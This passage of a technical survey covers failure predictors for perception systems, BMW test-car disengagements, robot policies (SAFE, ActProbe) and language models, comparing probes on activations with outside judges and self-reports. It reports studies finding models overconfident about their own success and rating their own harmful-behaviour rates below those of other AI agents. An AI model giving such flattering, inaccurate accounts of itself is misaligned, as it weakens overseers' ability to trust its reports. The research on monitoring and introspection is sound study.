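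TRIM reached only 70%, whereas the 2024 lidar work reported 93% with the same detector on the same dataset. TRIM's more compressed summary of the activations may explain part of the gap, but the labels probably explain more. The earlier label counted a miss anywhere around the car and required a close match between boxes. On a busy street, some object will nearly always fail that test, so a predictor can score well by recognising busy streets. Restricting the label to the road ahead makes this shortcut less useful. TRIM's AUROC also rose with a stricter matching requirement, so a higher score can simply mean that the errors were easier to predict.

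### Testing on another dataset

Keser and Knoll tested LFA on images from the same dataset as its training data, and TRIM's results all come from NuScenes. Such tests measure how well a predictor works on new images of familiar roads taken with familiar cameras. The earlier activation work includes harder tests, whose results contradict each other.

In their 2D work, Yatbaz and colleagues trained predictors on KITTI and tested them on BDD100K, and vice versa. The methods they tested this way had AUROCs of 69% to 92% within one dataset, but 33% to 67% across datasets. At 33%, the predictor tends to give lower failure scores to frames with errors than to those without, so the patterns it learned on one dataset are misleading on the other. Several predictors classified nearly every frame as an error. The simple statistics of mean, maximum and standard deviation did best across datasets, with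 AUROCs of only 53% to 67%. Rahman and colleagues had found a milder decline with those statistics, with AUROCs of 59% to 86% on the other dataset.

The counter-example is *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), also by Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub. They trained the detector on one dataset, trained the failure predictor on a second and tested both on a third, using KITTI, BDD100K and recordings from Waymo. The predictor read all layers over ten frames and estimated the detector's mAP for that stretch of video. Its AUROC for spotting a drop below 0.4 was between 86% and 93% in all eight combinations. (The numbers do not quite fit together. In one combination the predictor caught 95% of the drops with a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, which implies an AUROC of at least 89%, but the paper gives 87%.)

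The network's design probably doesn't explain this success. Yatbaz and colleagues tested a version of it without the ten-frame window, and it scored between 33% and 50% across datasets. The success may instead come from the window, which smooths out frame-to-frame jumps in mAP, or from the training data. Rahman and colleagues collected the failure labels on roads that were new to the detector and added artificial fog, snow and rain, so the predictor had already learned what the detector's activations look like when the detector performs poorly on unfamiliar scenes. Neither paper tests the two explanations separately.

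### From a wrong output to a failed task

Some perception errors endanger no one. One of the error frames in the 2024 lidar work contains a missed pedestrian and a missed vehicle, both behind the car, but it has the same label as if they had been in front. Predictors trained on such labels learn in large part to predict harmless misses. In *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier predictors, including their own, for giving all errors equal weight.

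Several researchers have proposed labels or scores that take the consequences of an error into account. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only objects that are in plain view and matter for the car's path. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates each error by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from an error that a monitor has already flagged. Their software constructs a plausible alternative version of the scene and checks whether the planned path would still be safe in it. In tests on recorded driving, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false alarms) for deciding when to start a safety manoeuvre was double that of the best existing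 method.

These methods calculate the danger from a model of driving. A robot can also learn from experience which perception errors lead to trouble, but the experience is expensive. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, point out that serious failures such as collisions are too rare to train a network that goes directly from camera images to a forecast of failure. It would memorise the few examples it had. They therefore split the problem:

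p(f | z) = ∫ p(f | φ) p(φ | z) dφ

Here f is a failure of the task, z is the sensor data, and φ denotes features of the data that are associated with perception errors. The robot uses p(φ | z) to find the parts of an image in which it is likely to misjudge distance. It can learn this term from thousands of harmless errors, which it labels by itself with a depth camera. The term p(f | φ) estimates how likely such an error is to stop or damage the robot. Only this term requires examples of actual failures, and learning it takes fewer examples because the first term already covers the hard task of interpreting the image.

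In practice, the robot uses three networks instead of computing the integral. The first examines small patches of the image and keeps those with more than a 50% chance of a distance error. The other two estimate the risk to the task from these patches. One takes them all together in their original positions, with the rest of the image blanked out, and the other takes them one at a time. The robot accepts a warning only if both of these networks agree. For training, the researchers used the moments just before a human operator reported a failure.

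The robot uses the warnings to choose its route. Its map is a set of places joined by connections, each with a travel time and a probability of failure. A warning raises that probability, and the robot weighs the extra time of a detour against the risk of getting stuck or crashing. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% chance of failure for a corridor, and the predictor gives 70% based on a camera image. The robot's estimate becomes 70%. If the predictor gives 70% again on the next visit, the estimate rises to 99.8%, because the update rule treats the two predictions as independent evidence. Two predictions from the same predictor about the same shiny wall are hardly independent, so the estimate can end up far too close to certainty.

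The predictor still helped the robot considerably. In a simulated town, the robot completed 97 of 100 tasks and avoided 14 of 15 catastrophic failures. A planner that counts past failures at each location to decide which locations to avoid completed 83 tasks and avoided 9 of the failures. With the predictor, a real wheeled robot completed all 11 tasks in an indoor maze and all 20 on one floor of a building, compared with 8 and 16 for the counting planner. The counting planner has to fail at a location before it learns to avoid it, whereas the predictor can recognise a dangerous surface on the first visit.

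All of these tests took place in locations absent from the training data. To find out what the split contributed, Rabiee and colleagues also trained a single network to predict failures directly from the simulated images. This network did about as well as their method in the familiar town but clearly worse in a new one.

However, a new location can produce the same kinds of failure as the training sites. The obstacles that caused failures in the tests were mostly blank or reflective surfaces, and the training sites also contained obstacles with a variety of textures and materials. In the new simulated town, the predictor identified more than 70% of failures, both catastrophic and minor. Most of its mistakes involved causes of failure that looked very different from anything in the training data.

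## How are the failures of a whole controller predicted?

An object detector's error belongs to one image, and a person can prove it by drawing the missing box. A controller's failure is harder to identify because each action changes the situation for the next one. In one simulated run in *SAFE*, the robot policy OpenVLA misses its grasp and goes on to the placing movement with an empty gripper. That movement may be good in itself, and it is wrong only because the grasp failed.

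Errors can also be too small to notice one at a time. A car that drifts sideways by 5 centimetres a second is a metre off course after 20 seconds, although no single steering command looks like a mistake.

Sometimes no component is clearly at fault. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a test car whose software plans a move into the left lane. The car stays on the right, and the software plans the move again with a sharper turn. This repeats until the software plans a stop and the safety driver takes over. Kuhn calls this a system-level failure, meaning that the car can no longer drive safely, whichever component is responsible.

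To predict failures of this kind, researchers give the predictor data from a stretch of time instead of a single image, and label the data by the outcome. The drawback is that engineers can learn little about the cause from a warning.

### Disengagements of BMW test cars

Between 2020 and 2022, Christopher Kuhn, Markus Hofbauer, Goran Petrovic and Eckehard Steinbach developed failure predictors for BMW's self-driving test cars in a joint project of BMW and the Technical University of Munich (TUM). They used recordings of the software driving on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel, whereas Hecker, Dai and Van Gool had used recordings of human driving.

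The first version, described in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020), treated the car as a black box and used only its motion and the number of objects the car had detected. It learned from three months of test drives and predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

Kuhn's doctoral thesis describes the method in the most detail. Its data cover six months of driving on city streets and motorways near Munich, at all times of day and in rain, snow and fog. Kuhn extracted the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements. For comparison, Kuhn also drew 2,549 ten-second stretches at random from undisturbed driving, bringing the total to about 14 hours.

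The simplest predictor in the thesis uses five measurements, taken ten times a second: speed, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn. Suppose a safety driver takes over 10 seconds into a sequence. Kuhn cuts the sequence into three-second samples, each starting a tenth of a second after the previous one, and labels them all "failure", including the first, which ends seven seconds before the takeover. Samples from undisturbed driving are labeled "success".

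A small recurrent network then learns to tell the two apart. A recurrent network works through a sequence step by step and carries a summary of what came before, so it can pick up a pattern such as braking followed by a swerve. This one is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type that can retain information over many steps. Its output is a failure score P between 0 and 1. Because measurements are noisy, Kuhn averages the last 30 scores:

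P̄_t = (P_t + P_{t−1} + … + P_{t−29}) / 30

The averaging makes the predictor steadier but slower to react. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1, the average takes about 1.5 seconds to pass 0.5.

Kuhn used 80% of the sequences for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. The test set contained 255 disengagements and 255 normal stretches. With three-second samples, the motion predictor classified 78.2% of the test data correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and its AUROC was 84.6%. Shorter and longer samples did worse. With the alarm threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.45, it detected 80% of disengagements, which at that accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of about 24%. This version no longer used the number of detected objects and was slightly less accurate than the first, despite having more data.

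The thesis does not mention splitting the data by drive or road. Test cars tend to cover the same roads repeatedly, so the training and test sets may contain different disengagements at the same junction. Daftry and colleagues set aside whole stretches of video to avoid a similar problem. The BMW results are therefore best read as applying to familiar roads.

### Adding the camera and the planned path

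The car's motion changes only once the software has begun to react. A camera can show the crowded junction beforehand, but 30 images for every prediction would be a lot to process. Kuhn therefore uses four, taken now and one, two and three seconds ago, turns them grey and subtracts each from the one after it:

D_t = {I_t − I_{t−1}, I_{t−1} − I_{t−2}, I_{t−2} − I_{t−3}}

I is an image, and its subscript is the time in seconds. The three differences become the red, green and blue channels of one picture. An unchanging road mostly cancels out, while a car cutting in from the right stands out in a different colour for each second.

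The resulting picture has the same format as an ordinary photograph, so Kuhn could start from ResNet50, an image classifier already trained on more than a million photographs, and retrain only its last layers. This helped because there were only about 2,000 disengagements to learn from. The camera predictor had an accuracy of 83.6% and an AUROC of 91.7%. It still predicted more than 82% of disengagements seven seconds before the takeover, compared with just over 75% for the motion predictor.

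Kuhn also tested two methods that use no recorded failures. One, called Arguing Machines, trains a second network to steer and treats disagreement with the car as a warning. Its reported accuracy was 90% five seconds ahead on a Tesla driving on motorways, but only 56.6% on the BMW data. The other method measures disagreement among five steering networks, and its accuracy was 63.1%. The low accuracies may be partly due to the steering networks, which had far less training data than the one in the Tesla study. Both methods also use only steering, and many reasons for a takeover have little to do with it. Still, both were much less accurate than the predictors trained on real disengagements.

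The camera and motion data complement each other. In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), the same four researchers averaged the failure scores from the camera predictor and the motion predictor. The camera predictor recognised generally difficult scenes several seconds before a failure, while the motion predictor reacted to sudden braking or swerving just before it. The averaged score predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

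A third source of information is the path that the car plans to drive. Ten times a second, the BMW software planned the next three seconds of driving as 30 points. When the software has trouble with an obstacle, successive plans may conflict while the car is still driving straight. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained an LSTM on sequences of these plans, using more than 2,600 disengagements. According to the thesis, planned paths before a disengagement were shorter on average, 30.9 metres against 34.2, and bent more sharply as the takeover approached.

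The planned path was more informative than the car's motion until about three seconds before the takeover. After that, the motion data was slightly more informative, because by then the changes of plan had affected how the car moved.

The final version averages all three scores with equal weight. The table gives the thesis's results for each combination, on the data set that includes planned paths.

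| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 78.8% | 85.2% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Camera | 85.1% | 91.5% |
| Motion and planned paths | 81.1% | 88.3% |
| Camera and motion | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| Camera and planned paths | 88.8% | 95.6% |
| All three | 89.1% | 95.6% |

Adding either the planned paths or the motion data to the camera input provides most of the improvement. Adding motion data to the camera and planned paths raises accuracy by only 0.3 points. With all three inputs, the model predicted more than 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15%, and its accuracy hardly changed between then and the takeover.

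### What the BMW predictors may have learned

The lead time is seven seconds because the recordings start ten seconds before each takeover and the first sample takes three seconds to fill. Nobody tested whether the failure score was already high half a minute earlier.

That would matter if the predictors mostly recognise difficult places. Kuhn drew the normal stretches at random, and on average the car drove faster in them than before a disengagement. The motion predictor relied on this difference. The car drove about half as fast in the normal stretches that the predictor wrongly flagged as in those it classified correctly, and more than 50% faster before the disengagements it missed than before those it caught. The predictor also did worse on left turns.

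So some of the accuracy probably comes from distinguishing slow, complicated streets from open road. This helps predict risk, because takeovers are more common on complicated streets. But it is a weaker ability than predicting that one crossing of a junction will go wrong when the last ten went well. A harder test would compare disengagements with uneventful drives through the same junctions at similar speeds.

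The disengagement label also covers two kinds of event. In some disengagements, the car's safety system gave up control, for example because the car was too close to another vehicle or the system's confidence in a detected object was too low. In others, the safety driver took over when the software would have kept driving. Predicting the first kind gives the driver more time, but the car would have alerted the driver anyway. The second kind is more dangerous, and Kuhn leaves separating the two to future work. Accuracy could therefore be lower than the overall 89% for failures that the safety system does not detect.

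Some takeovers may be impossible to predict seven seconds ahead. If a pedestrian steps into the road without warning, the earlier images can show at most that the car is approaching a place where people cross.

Kuhn is cautious about conditions outside the recorded data. The predictor could catch an unfamiliar situation that disturbs the car's motion in a familiar way. But if the software does not react to the new surroundings, the motion data may show nothing until it is too late. According to TUM, the predictor can recognise only situations that test cars have met before. The press release proposes sharing recordings across the fleet, so that each car can learn from the others' takeovers. This would add to the recorded data, but the people in the first car to meet a new situation might still get no warning.

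All of these results come from replayed recordings. The thesis proposes a trial in a real vehicle as a next step, and suggests that a high failure score could also make the car switch to more cautious driving.

### The "failure zone" of a robot policy

A household robot that follows written instructions can be given a new task at any time, so nobody can collect failures for every task beforehand. *SAFE* therefore uses a single failure predictor for all tasks and tests it on tasks it was not trained on.

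The idea came from a plot of a vision-language-action model's features, the long list of numbers from which the model's last stage computes movements at each planning step. Researchers recorded the features of the policy π0-FAST during LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tabletop tasks, and plotted each moment as a point in two dimensions. Whatever the task, the points from failing runs gathered in one region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". In one run, the points start outside this zone and move into it after the robot drops a pot.

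If failure looks similar inside the model whether the robot is handling a pot or a book, then a predictor trained on some tasks may work on others. The plot alone is weak evidence for this. It squeezes a very long list of numbers into two dimensions, which can distort distances, and it shows only one policy. A better check uses the distances themselves:

s_t = d(e_t, E_success) − d(e_t, E_failure)

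Here e_t stands for the current features, and d is their distance from the stored features of successful or failed runs. The score s_t is high when the robot is far from past successes and close to past failures. On unseen tasks, one version of this score had an AUROC of 84.6% with π0-FAST, the policy in the plot, but only 69% to 71% with the three other policies. The failure zone seems much clearer in some models than in others.

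*SAFE* replaces the fixed distance with a trained network of one or two layers, kept small so that it would not memorise the training tasks. The network adds less than a millisecond to each planning step. It comes in two versions.

The simpler version looks at each moment separately. A network g turns the features into a number, and the function σ squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running total:

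s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

After t steps the score can be at most t. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ_i [ y_i Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y_i) Σ_t s_t ]

where i runs over the training rollouts, and y_i is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one. In a failed rollout only the first term counts, and it is small when the score stays close to its maximum. In a successful one only the second counts, and it is small when the score stays near zero. If a failed run gets 0.9 at every step, its score after ten steps is 9 and the loss at that step is 1. A successful run with the same scores would have a loss of 9.

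The running total suits failures that build up gradually, but it can never decrease. If the robot drops a cup, picks it up again and finishes the task, the points added for the drop stay in the total.

The recurrent version uses an LSTM, so its score can fall again. It takes in the features one step after another and gives a score between 0 and 1. Its loss is the usual one for yes-or-no answers:

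L = −Σ_i Σ_t [ y_i log s_t + (1 − y_i) log(1 − s_t) ]

The paper leaves out the minus sign, without which training would reward wrong answers. For a failed run, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 at that step, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

The alarm uses a conformal threshold, μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at step t and h_t is a margin. This threshold is based on tasks from training, so its limit on false alarms may not hold on unseen tasks.

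### How well *SAFE* did on unseen tasks

The simulated tests covered four combinations of policy and task set. On LIBERO-10, the researchers trained on seven tasks and held out three for testing. The other set, SimplerEnv, has two kinds of robot with four tasks each, and the researchers held out one task per robot. The policy marked with a star in the table is another group's reproduction of π0.

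| Policy and tasks | Recurrent, seen | Recurrent, unseen | Simpler, seen | Simpler, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 70.2% | 72.5% | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 93.0% | 84.5% | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 77.0% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| π0*, SimplerEnv | 88.9% | 80.1% | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| Average AUROC | 82.3% | 77.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% |

*SAFE*'s scores drop only slightly on unseen tasks, by an average of about five points for the recurrent version and three for the simpler one. The best competing method fell from 81.3% to 73.9%. With OpenVLA, both versions of *SAFE* did better on the unseen tasks. Unfamiliar tasks are unlikely to be easier to judge. With only three tasks held out at a time, the result depends a good deal on which three they are, even after averaging over three different splits.

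These figures use the highest failure score from the whole run. A predictor therefore gets full credit even if its score rises only after the robot has failed, as seems to happen in some of the examples. On a real robot arm, one alarm came after the policy had frozen and another after an object had slipped from the gripper. Such late alarms are more detection than prediction, but they are still useful because the robot can stop and ask for help.

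The training labels may be part of the reason. Both losses treat every moment of a failed run as a failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same one-bit labels but make a weaker assumption, that a failed run contains at least one moment that looks worse than anything in a successful run. Their main loss for a pair of runs is

max(0, m − max_t s_t(failed) + max_t s_t(successful))

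The first loss term is zero once the highest score in the failed run exceeds the highest score in the successful run by a margin m. A second term finds the steepest rise in the failed run's score and pushes the average after that point above the average before it. The method's balanced accuracy, which weights failures and successes equally, was up to 11.7 points higher than that of the best earlier trained classifier. Its alarms came close to the moment people had marked as the start of the failure, although it was trained without such marks.

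### Warning from the movements alone

One competing method in the *SAFE* tests, which checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, did almost as well on unseen tasks (average AUROC 73.7%) as on seen ones (74.2%). The method isn't trained on failures, so it has fewer ways to depend on particular tasks.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor on this kind of signal. Many robot policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so two successive plans overlap. ActProbe's first signal is the average squared difference between the two plans where they overlap. Suppose the old plan moves the hand 2 centimetres forward in each of the next two steps, and the new plan moves it 2 centimetres forward and then 1 centimetre back. The differences are 0 and 3, and the signal is (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. A large value means the policy keeps changing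 its plan. OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, so its signal compares each movement with the previous one.

The second signal is the overall size of the planned movements, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. Movements tend to be small and smooth during normal progress, and large corrections often come before a failure.

An LSTM processes both signals over the run. A second small network combines the LSTM's summary with the latest values, so that the history does not mask a sudden jump. The predictor has about 24,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Like *SAFE*, it is trained on run outcomes, with every step of a failed run labeled as a failure.

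Besides the movements, ActProbe takes as input the written instruction and the share of the time limit that has passed. The instruction matters a lot. On coffee-making tasks, the AUROC was 82.3% with the right instruction, 62.8% in a version without instructions, and 40.0% with an instruction from an unrelated task. This may be because a large movement that is normal for opening a door can signal a failure when setting down a cup.

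To test early warning, Huang and colleagues used only the highest score from the first quarter of each run. The table compares ActProbe with the simpler version of SAFE, which they retrained on the same runs. RoboCasa is a set of simulated household tasks, and GR00T and π0.5 are two more robot policies.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE, seen | SAFE, unseen | ActProbe, seen | ActProbe, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
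| π0, LIBERO-10 | 77.3% | 58.9% | 80.1% | 71.4% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 80.9% | 67.9% | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 74.2% | 61.5% | 77.4% | 76.3% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 73.7% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| Average AUROC | 76.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

SAFE and ActProbe perform about equally well on familiar tasks, but on unseen tasks SAFE loses almost 12 points and ActProbe about two. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the features each method uses. A policy's internal features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a small network trained on them may learn what the training kitchens look like. The size of a movement and a change of plan carry less information about appearance.

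That explanation is plausible, but the clock complicates it. If a successful run ends as soon as the task is done, a run still going near the time limit has almost certainly failed, and a predictor with a clock can learn this without using the movements. This may explain much of the rise in ActProbe's AUROC on unseen tasks with OpenVLA, from about 73% for the first quarter of a run to 99.1% for the whole run. The clock could also affect the first-quarter figures, because with a limit of 400 steps, the first quarter of a failed run would last 100 steps, while that of a 200-step success would last only 50. The ablation tests do not remove the clock, so its contribution is unknown.

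The two papers' figures are also hard to compare. In the ActProbe tests, SAFE reached 80.9% with OpenVLA on seen tasks using a quarter of each run. The original SAFE paper reports 72.7% for the same policy and task set using entire runs.

Huang and colleagues then took the predictor from simulation to a real humanoid robot, which had to pick up a pear or a milk carton and put it in a dish. Neither the objects nor the robot had appeared in training. The researchers recorded 12 attempts at each task and ran the predictors on the recordings, counting a prediction as correct if the predictor raised an alarm on a failure or raised none on a success. ActProbe was right in 11 of the 24 attempts, SAFE in 5 and the method that compares successive plans in 1.

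ActProbe's 11 out of 24 is a poor result, although the paper presents it as successful transfer because ActProbe did best. The better of two fixed rules, always raising the alarm or never raising it, would have been right at least 12 times, whatever the mix of failures and successes. Random guessing would almost never do as badly as 1 out of 24. More likely, nearly all attempts had the same outcome and the failure score stayed on the wrong side of the threshold almost every time. All the thresholds came from simulated runs, and movements on the real robot may have had a different scale. The failure scores might still have ranked the attempts sensibly, but the alarms were of little use.

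ActProbe worked better where a false alarm does little harm. When a policy learns by trial and error in simulation, attempts that are bound to fail waste computing time. Huang and colleagues used ActProbe to end such attempts early, and the policy reached the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps. They retrained the predictor after every update of the policy, so the failures it learned from always came from a recent version of the policy.

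### What counts as a failure, and how often it happens

In the BMW data, a failure is a takeover, so its exact time is known but its outcome is not. A robot fails when it doesn't finish its task, and this outcome is known even though the failure has no exact time. Damage along the way doesn't count as failure, so an arm that knocks over a glass and then finishes its task is labeled successful.

Failures make up about half of the data in most of these experiments, for different reasons. Kuhn matched each disengagement with one normal stretch of driving. Disengagements are rare in real traffic, and a fleet of test cars produced about 2,500 in six months. For its tests on a real arm, *SAFE* used 30 successes and 30 failures from each of 13 tasks. In simulation, policies can fail often enough to balance the data without any selection. In the tests by Park and colleagues, OpenVLA completed only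 51% of its LIBERO-10 runs.

The AUROC does not depend on the ratio of failures to successes, but the share of alarms that are correct does. A predictor that does well when half the cases are failures will raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare enough.

Rare failures are also hard to collect. *SAFE* left out one simulated task, picking up a drink can, because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. At that rate, gathering the 30 failures per task used on the real arm would take about 1,500 attempts.

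## Does the predictor need to see inside the system it watches?

A failure predictor can work from the monitored system's input, its internal activations or its output, and there is an argument for each. The forest drone's predictor used only the camera image. *SAFE* uses the internal features of a robot policy, while ActProbe, built by Huang and colleagues, uses only the output movements.

A predictor that needs only the input can warn of a failure before the system runs, and it works with any system, including one whose maker keeps the internals secret. For example, the camera-based detector in *ReAP* (2026) checks new images without waiting for the robot policy to compute anything.

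A network's activations may contain signs of trouble that are missing from its output, since a network that answers "yes" has reduced thousands of numbers to one word. The input contains at least as much information as the activations, because the network computes them from it. But activations are more practical to use because the network has already done the difficult processing of the input, so a small predictor can learn from few examples.

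The error appears in the output, which a separate model can examine together with the input. Because this model was trained differently, it may not share the monitored system's blind spots.

The clearest comparisons come from language models, because researchers can give them thousands of questions with known answers and have one model predict another's errors.

### Does a model predict its own errors best?

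If a model has private information about its own errors, it should predict them better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026) with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two language models of similar size. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The researchers then trained copies of each model to predict which questions the original model had answered correctly, and which the other model had. Some copies saw only the question, and others also saw the answer.

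| Whose errors | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen | Llama | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Llama | Llama | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Llama | Qwen | 75.3% | 87.5% |

Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did, by almost nine points when it could see the answers. It is the stronger model, with 83.5% on MMLU against 78.3%, so it is better placed to recognise a wrong answer. With only the question to go on, the two were much closer. (The paper's summary uses accuracy, where Llama scored 77.6% on its own errors and Qwen 78.2%. But a predictor that always said "correct" would also score about 78%, so the AUROC is more informative.)

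The same pattern appeared without any training. Xiao and colleagues had five smaller models judge one another's answers, and Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. Its AUROC on Gemma3-4B's answers was 82.2%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma3-4B itself.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Masked by Consensus* that such tests hide a small private signal. Language models tend to get the same questions right, and the three in their study agreed on about 80% of factual questions. If a predictor could tell perfectly from Llama's activations whether Llama would be right, its forecasts would also be correct for Qwen about 80% of the time, without any information from inside Qwen.

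The researchers trained linear probes, classifiers that add up activations with learned weights, on each model's activations at the end of the question. Across all questions, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions of this kind, probes on a model's own activations did better in all nine comparisons, closing about 5% of the gap between the other probe's AUROC and a perfect score, but they had no advantage on mathematics questions.

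This difference makes sense because whether a model can retrieve a fact depends on its training, while a hard sum is hard for most models. The advantage on factual questions was also absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it reflects memory retrieval.

However, the practical benefit is small. The test uses only questions on which the models disagree, so any signal of the other model's own success misleads the outside probe about the watched model. Ordinary use also includes questions on which the models agree, and with those included, most of the advantage of seeing inside the watched model disappears.

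### How much do activations add?

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations recorded after a model had processed a question but before it had written anything. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probes predicted success on mathematics problems with an AUROC of 84%, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies in the question. The gap was smaller on coding tasks, at 91% against 86% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and for one DeepSeek model the word-frequency classifier did slightly better than the probe.

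The probes became less accurate when a model reasoned for longer. As the researchers raised the reasoning level of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, its success rate in mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 78% to 64%. One likely reason is that more of what determines the outcome happens after the probe takes its reading. A small nonlinear network still reached an AUROC of 76%, so the early activations retained some of the signal.

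These results are compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues. Activations can be more useful than word counts, but a capable outside model might extract the same information from the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a similar question using activations from the first 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer. For answers that had not yet reached a conclusion, a probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 75.8%, against 64.1% for a word-frequency classifier. But across questions, the activations did not beat a language model fine-tuned to read the same text.

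A predictor can also run after the full answer is written. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) presents Gnosis, a network with about 5 million parameters that reads the language model's last-layer activations and its attention maps, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. On competition mathematics answered by Qwen3-1.7B, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 95%, compared with 90% for the better of two outside judges with 8 billion parameters. Gnosis took 25 milliseconds per answer, while that judge took 930 or more.

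Gnosis did not beat the outside judges in every case. On gpt-oss-20B's mathematics answers, its AUROC was 85%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 92%. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of inside access, because Gnosis was trained on answers by the model it monitored, whereas the judges were general-purpose models.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much activations improve error prediction. They first built the best predictor they could without activations, using the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. Then they added the activations. The AUROC rose by about 0.4 points when the models had to recall the codes of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques, and by 3.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions. The first task left little room for improvement,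 since for one model the code it produced was enough by itself for an AUROC of 98%. Even so, a probe that performs well alone may add very little to a predictor that already uses the outputs.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to predict whether a model will fail is to ask it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested was overconfident, but most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Both can be true of the same model. For example, a model that gives 90% for every task it will solve and 80% for every task it will fail has a perfect AUROC, but is badly overconfident if it solves only half of them.

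In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each model could solve half of its contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. After several contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. The models chose sensibly given their own estimates of whether they would succeed, but those estimates were overconfident.

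Working through a task did not reliably improve the models' estimates either. On longer software tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked the models for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the beginning. The newest models in these tests were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

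In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine behaviours, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Each model predicted its own rates under different conditions, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
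|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's statements about itself were therefore no more accurate than its statements about AI in general, and the frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones. Models also described themselves favourably. When predicting from a description, they put their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general.

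One of the nine tests is especially close to failure prediction because it measures how well a model does in each exam subject. On that test, other models' results correlated at 0.83 with the model's own, while the model's item-by-item predictions about itself correlated at only 0.43. Models mostly do worse in the same subjects, so a model had little private information that could help it predict its own results.

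### How a signal can be present and still go unreported

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced a signal of logical validity through Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. They gave the model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them invalid. It answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe on its activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 96%, even for forms of argument absent from the probe's training data.

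The model chooses its answer by computing a score for each word and comparing them:

m = score("yes") − score("no")

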